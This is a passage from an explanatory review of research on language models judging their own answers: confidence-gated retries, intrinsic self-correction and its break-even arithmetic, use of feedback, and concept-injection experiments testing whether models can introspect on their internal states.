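3. A small statistical classifier uses the two scores to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. Cao and colleagues fitted it to Sonnet's results on the 100 test problems, because the same score can mean different things from different models.
4. For another attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, confidence scores and reasons, along with an instruction to try a different method. It does not see its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. It can make up to four attempts.
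5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge reads their reasoning in random order, without the confidence scores, and picks one.

In one case, Sonnet had to name the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Its scores were 0.30 before answering and 0.18 after, and the program let it make all four attempts. Each attempt gave a different province, and the judge picked the right one.

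Cao and colleagues ran the harness with Sonnet on 1,859 problems covering expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Right answers | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Forced longer reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, ranked by a separate scoring model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
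| Four attempts, combined by a model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The 8.6-point gain is in accuracy. Sonnet did not get better at judging itself, since the harness only used the judgments Sonnet already made. The harness also beat the fixed sets of four attempts at a lower cost, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence scores, because the harness also gave the model feedback between attempts and chose the final answer differently.

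A more direct test used 100 of the problems and replaced the classifier's decisions with random ones, keeping the average number of attempts the same. The harness got 47.0% right, random retries 45.7% and a single attempt 44.0%. The 95% interval for the harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the test is far too small to show that confidence-based retries were better. There is clearer evidence that the scores were useful for deciding when to stop. First attempts that the harness accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random.

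The harness raised accuracy from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet started with low confidence, but accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on problems where it started with high confidence. Confident mistakes are hard to catch with this method because high confidence doesn't trigger another attempt.

The confidence scores were also much better at comparing problems than at comparing answers to one problem. Their standard deviation was 0.27 across problems but typically only 0.05 across attempts at the same problem. In the 100-problem test, picking the attempt with the highest confidence score out of four gave the right answer 44.0% of the time, no better than making one attempt. Scores like Sonnet's could help choose which problems to work on further, but they would help little in picking the best of several answers as training data.

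### Choosing a prompt

Wang and Zhao tested models from 2023 or earlier, Elenjical and colleagues used small open models, and Cao and colleagues ran their full harness on only one model. These results may not hold for newer or larger models, so anyone choosing a prompt should test it on the model they plan to use.

1. Decide what the self-judgment is for. If only right answers matter, compare prompts on accuracy and cost. If people will read the answers, test whether the wording helps them tell reliable claims from doubtful ones. If software will decide when to retry or call a person, ask for a numerical score.
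2. Start with a plain prompt and a step-by-step one. In *Think²*, the better of these two either beat the planning cycle or came within 1.5 points of it on every task.
3. Try a structured prompt if the model has training in reasoning and the task involves several dependent steps. Allow enough room for the output, and count the answers that the model fails to finish.
4. For a numerical score, fit the stopping rule on one set of problems and test it on another. Compare the rule with random retries that use the same number of attempts.
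5. Keep the cheapest prompt that passes, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

If a prompt increases hedging equally on claims the model makes in every sample and on claims that vary, it has probably changed only the model's tone. If the model says "sure" less often but its confidence ranks the same answers no better, the prompt has probably changed only the model's caution, as in the earlier worked example. Long checks that rarely change an answer, or that spoil as many right answers as they fix, are another warning sign. It is also a warning sign if readers trust the model more but it makes no fewer errors and its confidence matches correctness no better.

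One way to test a system that acts on confidence scores is to shuffle the scores among the problems and run it again. If it does just as well, the model's self-judgment was not contributing to the result.

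## Prompting a model to find and correct its own errors

A model can also finish an answer first and look for mistakes afterwards. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows it the answer and asks for a critique.
3. A third prompt shows it the question, the answer and the critique, and asks for a revised answer.

Some versions combine the last two steps, and others repeat them several times. Researchers call the procedure intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right. The critique is monitoring and the revision is control. Monitoring can fail because the model misses an error or reports one that isn't there, and control can fail because the model finds a real error but can't fix it.

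### Early gains and the answer key

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model drafts, critiques and revises in a loop without further training. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes down what went wrong in one attempt and reads those notes before the next. Both papers reported gains. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, put Self-Refine's average gain at 20% across its tasks, though its gains on mathematical reasoning were modest even with outside signals. Later in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy usually failed to improve and often fell.

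Part of the disagreement came from experiments in which a program compares each answer with an answer key and asks the model for a revision only if the answer is wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, use this design openly and point out that accuracy can't fall under it, because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer. They also list Reflexion among the methods that have used correct answers as feedback.

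The effect can be large. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. If the program sends back only the 30 wrong answers and the model picks at random from the other three options, it will fix about 10 of them. Accuracy rises from 70% to about 80%, though the model never judged its own answers. Sending back only wrong answers is a fair way to test a system that has a checker, such as a programming assistant that can run tests, but the gain isn't evidence that the model can find its own errors.

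The original prompts are still unreliable with more recent models. Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine and one of Reflexion on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition math. Average accuracy fell in six of the eight combinations of model and method. The largest drop was from 69% to 55%, for DeepSeek-R1 with Reflexion. On puzzles where the goal is to write an expression equal to 24, Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85% to 52%, because it corrected wrong answers on 5% of the puzzles and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 38%.

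Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune these prompts. Each year of the math competition also had only 30 problems. In their own method, the model describes the task's variables and constraints and then solves the task again, without critiquing its first answer. Average accuracy rose by 3 to 24 points, which suggests some of the benefit of a second attempt can come from a better reading of the problem.

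### Repairs and damage

A model that revises its answers without an answer key can change right answers to wrong ones. If most of its original answers were right, accuracy can fall even when the model corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, and revision corrects 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, the model gains 6 right answers and loses 7, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

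In general, let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*,

and revision helps only if

*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Self-correction raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% only if the model corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, the first rate must be more than 2.3 times the second, at 90% more than 9 times, and at 95% more than 19 times. A prompt that helps one model can therefore hurt a more accurate successor, even if both rates stay the same.

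If *r* and *h* stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves accuracy toward the break-even point, *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is 67% in the example. A model that starts at 50% would go to 55%, then 58.5%, then about 61%. Each gain is 1 − *r* − *h*, or 0.7, times the previous one. Real rates probably change between rounds, since the errors left after one check are often harder to spot, but the calculation shows why the gain in the first round is a poor guide to the gain in the tenth.

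### Which tasks benefit

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, expected revision to work best where the model can check an answer against explicit rules or where the problem requires a lot of reasoning. They tested five models on:

- 234 logic problems that ask for true or false values satisfying every clause of a formula
- about 900 puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, some with short answers and some multiple-choice
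- 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions
- the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

The revision prompts contained no answers or outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that revision corrected, then the percentage of right answers that it made wrong. These rates are calculated from Stav and colleagues' figures, which are given as shares of the whole test.

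| Model | Logic | Puzzles, short answer | Puzzles, multiple choice | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / 1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 100 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

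Revision improved every model's score on the logic problems, raising Claude Haiku from 76% to 94% and Mistral from 35% to 65%. Finding values that satisfy a formula is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the clauses one at a time, and the revision prompt instructed the models to do that. The first prompt did not, so some of the gain may come from more specific instructions and the extra computation. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a second independent attempt. The task shows what a model can do when checking is easy, but self-checking isn't much needed here because a short program could check the answers perfectly.

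On the expert questions, a model's score could rise even when its self-judgment looked very poor. Claude Haiku started with 22 right answers out of 200, changed 17 of them to wrong ones and corrected 22 wrong answers, finishing with 27. Its score rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that mostly guessed again would produce a similar pattern. Only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite made statistically significant gains on these questions.

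To see what distinguished the puzzles where revision helped, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 types of puzzle for how easy they were to check and how much reasoning they required. Each type's average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning. Revision raised accuracy by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered it by 4 on film recommendations. Geometric shapes were among the exceptions. The two models rated them as requiring a lot of reasoning, but revision lowered accuracy on them by 2 points.

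Most word-game scores rose slightly, but Claude Haiku's score in Codenames fell. The model changed its clue on 99% of turns, so the revision prompt was acting as an instruction to change the answer regardless of what the first one was like. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs work. They propose choosing when to revise by type of task, but give no numerical rule.

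### Deciding when to accept a revision

Zhang (2026) looked for a more precise rule in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which covers 29 open models and three benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, school math, and questions about whether correlations support a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on passage questions, 10 of 28 on math and 9 of 26 on causal claims.

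Zhang gives full counts for six of these tests. The fifth column below applies the break-even formula to them.

| Model and task | Right at first | Spoiled | Repaired | Repairs needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, passages | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
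| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, math | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, causal claims | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 6.7% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal claims | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 6.1% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points while the larger model's fell, because the smaller model started with so few right answers.

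Error correction probably doesn't explain all of that gain. In *Think²*, a Llama 3 model of about the same size scored around 80% on school math with a plain prompt, so 17.4% looks too low to reflect ability alone. At least one of Zhang's math runs allowed only 256 tokens per answer. Revision may have helped partly by finishing answers cut off by that limit or putting them into a form the scoring program could read.

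The software around the model can also hide what revision does. OLMo 3 7B got 533 math problems right before and after revision. The model had to reply with "keep" or "change", and the program kept the first answer whenever the reply was unclear, which happened 432 times. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model had always replied "keep".

The wording of the instruction also affected how much harm revision did. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same first answers on the passage questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers fixed.

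Zhang then compared three policies for each model and task: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or use a gate. The gate is a small classifier that decides whether to ask for a revision. It uses information available after the first answer, such as word probabilities, length and whether the answer has the required format, and it learns from questions with known answers. Zhang's formula for the value of a gate implies revising a question when

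P(repair) > λ × P(damage) + η × cost,

where λ is how bad a spoiled answer is compared with the value of a repaired one, and η is the weight on extra computation. The experiments used λ = 1 and η = 0, so they counted only accuracy.

The gate's best result was for Qwen2.5 7B on the passage questions, where accuracy was 80.8% from keeping every answer, 72.3% from revising every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. For Llama 3.1 8B on math, the gate scored only 0.6 points more than revising every answer. For a Qwen3 coding model on causal claims, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%.

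The policy that Zhang's procedure selected did at least as well as keeping the first answers in 72 of the 82 tests and worse in the other 10. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on questions that weren't used to fit it. Anyone adding a revision step can still use the comparison by counting how many answers revision corrects and how many it spoils on a sample of questions with known answers, choosing among the three policies, and checking the choice on new questions.

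### Changes of mind during reasoning

Models trained to reason at length sometimes write "wait" partway through a solution and switch to another approach. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 highlighted these "aha moments", which look like unprompted self-correction. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such switches improve answers. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million reasoning traces on math, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a switch only if it had both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

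Changes of mind appeared in about 6% of traces. The smallest Qwen model produced most of the data, and its traces were right 2.6% of the time with a change and 16.4% without one. That overall gap is exaggerated because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On math alone, traces were right 14% of the time with a change and 33% without. On crosswords, traces with a change were right more often, 20% of the time compared with 10%.

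When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, those in which the model changed its mind were 8 points less accurate on math, with no clear difference on crosswords. This still doesn't show that changing course causes errors, since a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. But it is evidence against treating the word "wait" as a sign that the model has caught a mistake.

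Prompting for reconsideration worked better. After the small Qwen model answered, the researchers prompted it again with "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Math accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 correct ones to wrong. Crossword accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, and Rush Hour accuracy barely changed. The gains were larger when the model's word probabilities indicated uncertainty, which supports using uncertainty to decide when to ask the model to reconsider.

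The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so the cue helped because most of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, the cue would reduce the accuracy of any model that started above about 51%. The researchers also did not test a second attempt without the cue, so the extra attempt may account for some of the gain.

### When the feedback is good

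With outside feedback, a model needs much less self-judgment because it no longer has to discover whether there is an error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of flawed responses with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic data, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Every response had a problem to fix, so these figures measure only how often the models repaired flawed responses.

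Feedback doesn't guarantee a correct revision, however. *Feedback Friction* tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended reasoning) on tasks that included competition math, science questions and trivia. The models had up to ten rounds, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. It was given the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and explained what was wrong without revealing the answer.

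Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues found that even the best models stayed below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback they got, by 15–25% on competition math and 3–8% on graduate-level science. Another model classified the two Claude versions' remaining errors and attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, although eliminating rejected options would eventually have left the right one.

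Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried raised accuracy a little, but not to the target. Overconfidence did not seem to explain the resistance, because the model's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it improved. The familiarity of the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain it either.

Newer models can do much better, at least on mechanical tasks. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing text that met exact requirements, such as a word count, specified words in certain positions, or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text failed to meet. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. These tasks involve no difficult reasoning,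 so the results don't show that the newest models would also reach the target in *Feedback Friction*, which tested older models.

Neither size alone nor better first drafts explained the differences. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large. When Llama and three other open models revised the same drafts toward an exact word count, Llama's success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher. The ability to act on feedback is therefore at least partly separate from the ability to write a good first answer, and training can change it, as instruction training did for the Llama and Qwen models in this study.

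Failed runs tended to repeat themselves, with 79% to 90% containing an exact copy of an earlier draft, depending on the type of requirement. To test whether the conversation history was causing this, the researchers deleted the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and its list of problems. On the word-count task, this raised the chance of a new draft at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models more likely to repeat themselves. A repeated draft is a useful sign that further rounds may be wasted, but starting a fresh conversation only sometimes fixes the problem.

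## Prompting a model to report its internal states

An experimenter can check a model's judgment of whether its answer is right against an answer key, but there is no answer key for a model's report of what is happening inside it. Models have learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so they can write a convincing description whether or not it is true. A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate, the internal state it describes caused it, and the model did not infer it from the visible text. A model that could introspect might notice that it had guessed, even when its written reasoning looked sound.

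### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created an answer key by planting known states in Anthropic's Claude models. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates the activations before passing them on. Concept injection works as follows:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
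2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remainder is a pattern, or vector, that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the bread vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer while the model reads the question and replies.
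5. Run the same conversation without the vector to count false alarms.

The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so any consistent difference in the replies has to come from the activations. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the concept word, because otherwise the model could have noticed itself writing about bread, for example, and inferred that bread was the injected concept.

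Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The commercial Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Weak injections often went undetected, and strong ones overwhelmed the model. When "dust" was injected too strongly, for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. In another failed trial, the model denied detecting anything and then said the ocean was calm, so the injected concept had affected its output without the model recognizing it.

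Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the model more likely to say "yes". They did not raise the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. A revised prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections, so it was probably not claiming detections just to bring up the concept.

The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

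Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-monitoring. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model therefore used its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge whether an output was its own.

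### Twenty-four prompts

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how prompts affect these reports. The researchers ran a fixed opening exchange through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while injecting a concept into the middle third of its layers. They then stopped injecting, asked the model about the injection, began its reply with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The earlier injection could still affect the answer because the model caches intermediate results for earlier text and uses them when it processes later text.

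Only the cache still held any trace of the concept. The injection had ended, so the model could not respond to an ongoing disturbance. It also could not work out the answer from its own writing, because the opening exchange was the same every time.

The prompts described the intervention in one of four ways:

- truthfully, as a concept injected into the model's activations
- falsely, as fine-tuning of the model's weights toward a concept
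- vaguely, as something that makes a concept "more salient", followed by a question about whether any concept seemed salient
- poetically, as a concept that echoes or lingers.

The researchers combined each description with each of six options for background reading. One document explained how a model's later processing can draw on its earlier activations, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Four others were filler text in mock Latin, a poetic passage about attention, a cheerful piece about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. The sixth option was no document.

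With the truthful description and no document, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document on introspection, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without injection, the document raised the probability by only 0.6 points. That increase would have been much larger if the document had only made the model more willing to say "yes".

However, the explanation did not have to be accurate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one. Chance is 50%. With the document on introspection, the truthful description scored 70% and the false description 84%. The vague question scored 68% with no document and 84% with the filler text, the best result for this model. The vague question's success is harder to interpret, since a model could call a concept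 salient because it was active, without detecting any change.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage teaches models to deny having internal states. Talk of manipulating a model's internals might trigger this denial unless a document argues against it, while a vague question might not trigger it. They did not test this explanation.

The control questions gave mixed results. Under the truthful description, injection moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but it moved the answers to questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With several of the documents, these answers moved more than the answer about injection did. Injection can evidently push a model toward "yes" when it is unsure, but this doesn't fully explain the 39.1-point change in the answer about injection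 with the document on introspection. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concepts.

The document's effect also depended on the model. These are the balanced accuracies with the truthful description:

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
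| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

After reading the document on introspection, Llama claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. Its balanced accuracy implies that it said "yes" in only about 73% of the trials that had one. Every document helped Qwen2.5-72B, including the gardening article and the filler, with scores from 79% to 94%. Tests on the Qwen models alone would not have revealed that the document on introspection would make Llama's reports worse than guessing.

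### Revealing an ability or creating one

A prompt can improve a model's reports by drawing out information the model already computes or by giving it a new ability. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fit the first explanation better. The researchers applied the model's final word-prediction step to the activations in its earlier layers, to see what it would have answered if processing had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across prompts, so the information was present even when the model went on to answer "no".

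The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, and its activations carried some information about the right choice. At layer 62, with the truthful description, they contained 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection, out of the 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. With the document, the model gave the right concept about 30% of the probability on average, compared with 11% by chance. The concepts "programming" and "truth" accounted for nearly three-quarters of the probability given to correct answers, and the model almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

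The false description and the filler text also worked, though neither contains anything true about how to introspect. This is further evidence that the prompt doesn't work by teaching the model. But information about the concept increased inside the model too, so the document must have changed how the model processed the question, rather than only lifting a filter at the end.

A prompt that reveals a signal can only draw on what training has already made possible, which limits what it can contribute to a self-improving loop. For a successor to do better than its prompted predecessor, training would have to strengthen the signal or the successor's ability to use it.

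Training seems to have created part of the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about the same share of trials with one, but afterward it could distinguish the two kinds of trial.

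The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B publish the model at each stage of training, so Macar and colleagues could see when the ability to detect injections appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still claimed detections more often without an injection than with one. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one, its detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false-alarm rate.

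When Macar and colleagues repeated this kind of training with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, the gap was 14.4 points. It fell to 0.6 points when they shuffled which response in each pair was labeled better. No single subject in the training data was necessary. The ability was therefore a by-product of learning to prefer some responses over others. It was also weak, since the model trained on the 5,000 pairs detected and correctly named the concept in only 7.0% of trials with an injection.

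In Gemma, the researchers traced part of the mechanism. Some features in the later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress these later ones. When the researchers reset the later features to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. These later features responded much less to injection in the version of Gemma before post-training, which suggests that post-training helped build the mechanism.

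The finished model also had more ability than it normally showed. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

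Prompts had smaller and less predictable effects. Macar and colleagues tested seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B. The original, one that offered another topic to discuss, and one that urged caution all produced moderate detection without false alarms. Detection fell and false alarms rose in both models when the prompt described an injection as something "on the tip of your tongue" or asked whether the model noticed anything unusual without mentioning injections. A hint about what an internal state feels like can therefore make reports less accurate.

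### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both notices an injection and names its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the two separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, each model at its best layer detected 53.9% (Qwen) and 31.7% (Llama) of injections. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither gave a false alarm, although there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

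The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, as if they had detected a disturbance and filled in a default concept.

Three further experiments support this explanation:

- Placing the injected word in the conversation beforehand raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
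- Stopping the injection before Qwen replied had little effect on detection. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in the middle and later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The model seems to detect the injection early, with little information about which concept was injected. The injection then keeps pushing the model's words toward that concept as it writes.

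Even the detection results need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald focused on layers where it was more likely to report one in itself. At one of these layers, 29% of the time it still claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it answered "yes" to a question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the original question, but they show that injection can make a model agree with strange claims when the prompt resembles the original one.

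Lederman and Mahowald argue that this account is compatible with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results with the list of nine concepts. Generic noise would not point to the right item, but they say an injected concept can persist and influence the choice without the model recognizing it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on what their results show. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68), but neither larger model showed a significant correlation. Macar and colleagues found that detection and identification depend on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma.

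### Introspection or anomaly detection

A model might report an injected thought because it represents the change to its own state, or because some simpler process responds to anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares the simpler process to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a threshold. The program could be highly accurate without monitoring its state in any richer sense. The paper argues that strong introspection requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state.

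To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, which made the input unusual without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they often labelled the obsession prompts as injections too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

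Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the usual test may show only that a model is sensitive to irregularity. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that text also changes a model's activations, so a model might have access to its state and still be wrong about what caused the change.

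Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report depends on the anomaly through an internal route and does more than translate it directly into words. Their models had to say which of ten positions in a text contained an injected concept, or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size did not work.

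Zou and colleagues also found that one group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and another affected which position it named. When they gave the two groups activations from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position that matched the second group's activations. This is good evidence that the reports depend on an organized internal process, but it doesn't show that the process represents the model's state as a state, which Singh and colleagues require.

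Asking for a position also avoids a weakness of yes-or-no questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections can make models more likely to answer "yes" in general, which does not help a model choose among ten positions.

Finding which sentence was altered may still require very little access to the model's own processing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from OLMo 3 32B's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. Just before post-training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights.

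The location of an injection is thus easy to read from the activations, and a model can learn to report it without being able to inspect its reasoning more broadly. The 89.6% score also qualifies Macar and colleagues' result, since a model can learn to locate a disturbance before post-training even if it can't yet give reliable yes-or-no answers about one. But the score fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the vector six layers later.

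Much of the dispute is about how strictly to define "introspection". The experiments establish that changes inside a model can cause some accurate reports, but not that the model has second-order monitoring. Lindsey and Pearson-Vogel et al. each say that their own results do not demonstrate such monitoring directly.

### Judging ordinary answers

A model that detects an injected concept may still be unable to detect its own mistakes. An injection adds a pattern that doesn't fit the surrounding text, but a wrong answer usually comes from the same processing as a right one. If a model has learned a common misconception, repeating it may produce no unusual pattern to detect.

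Singh and colleagues also examined a test that doesn't disturb the model, in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Earlier successes on this test therefore do not show that models were reading their own states. Surface cues were a similar problem in Ackerman's delegation game.

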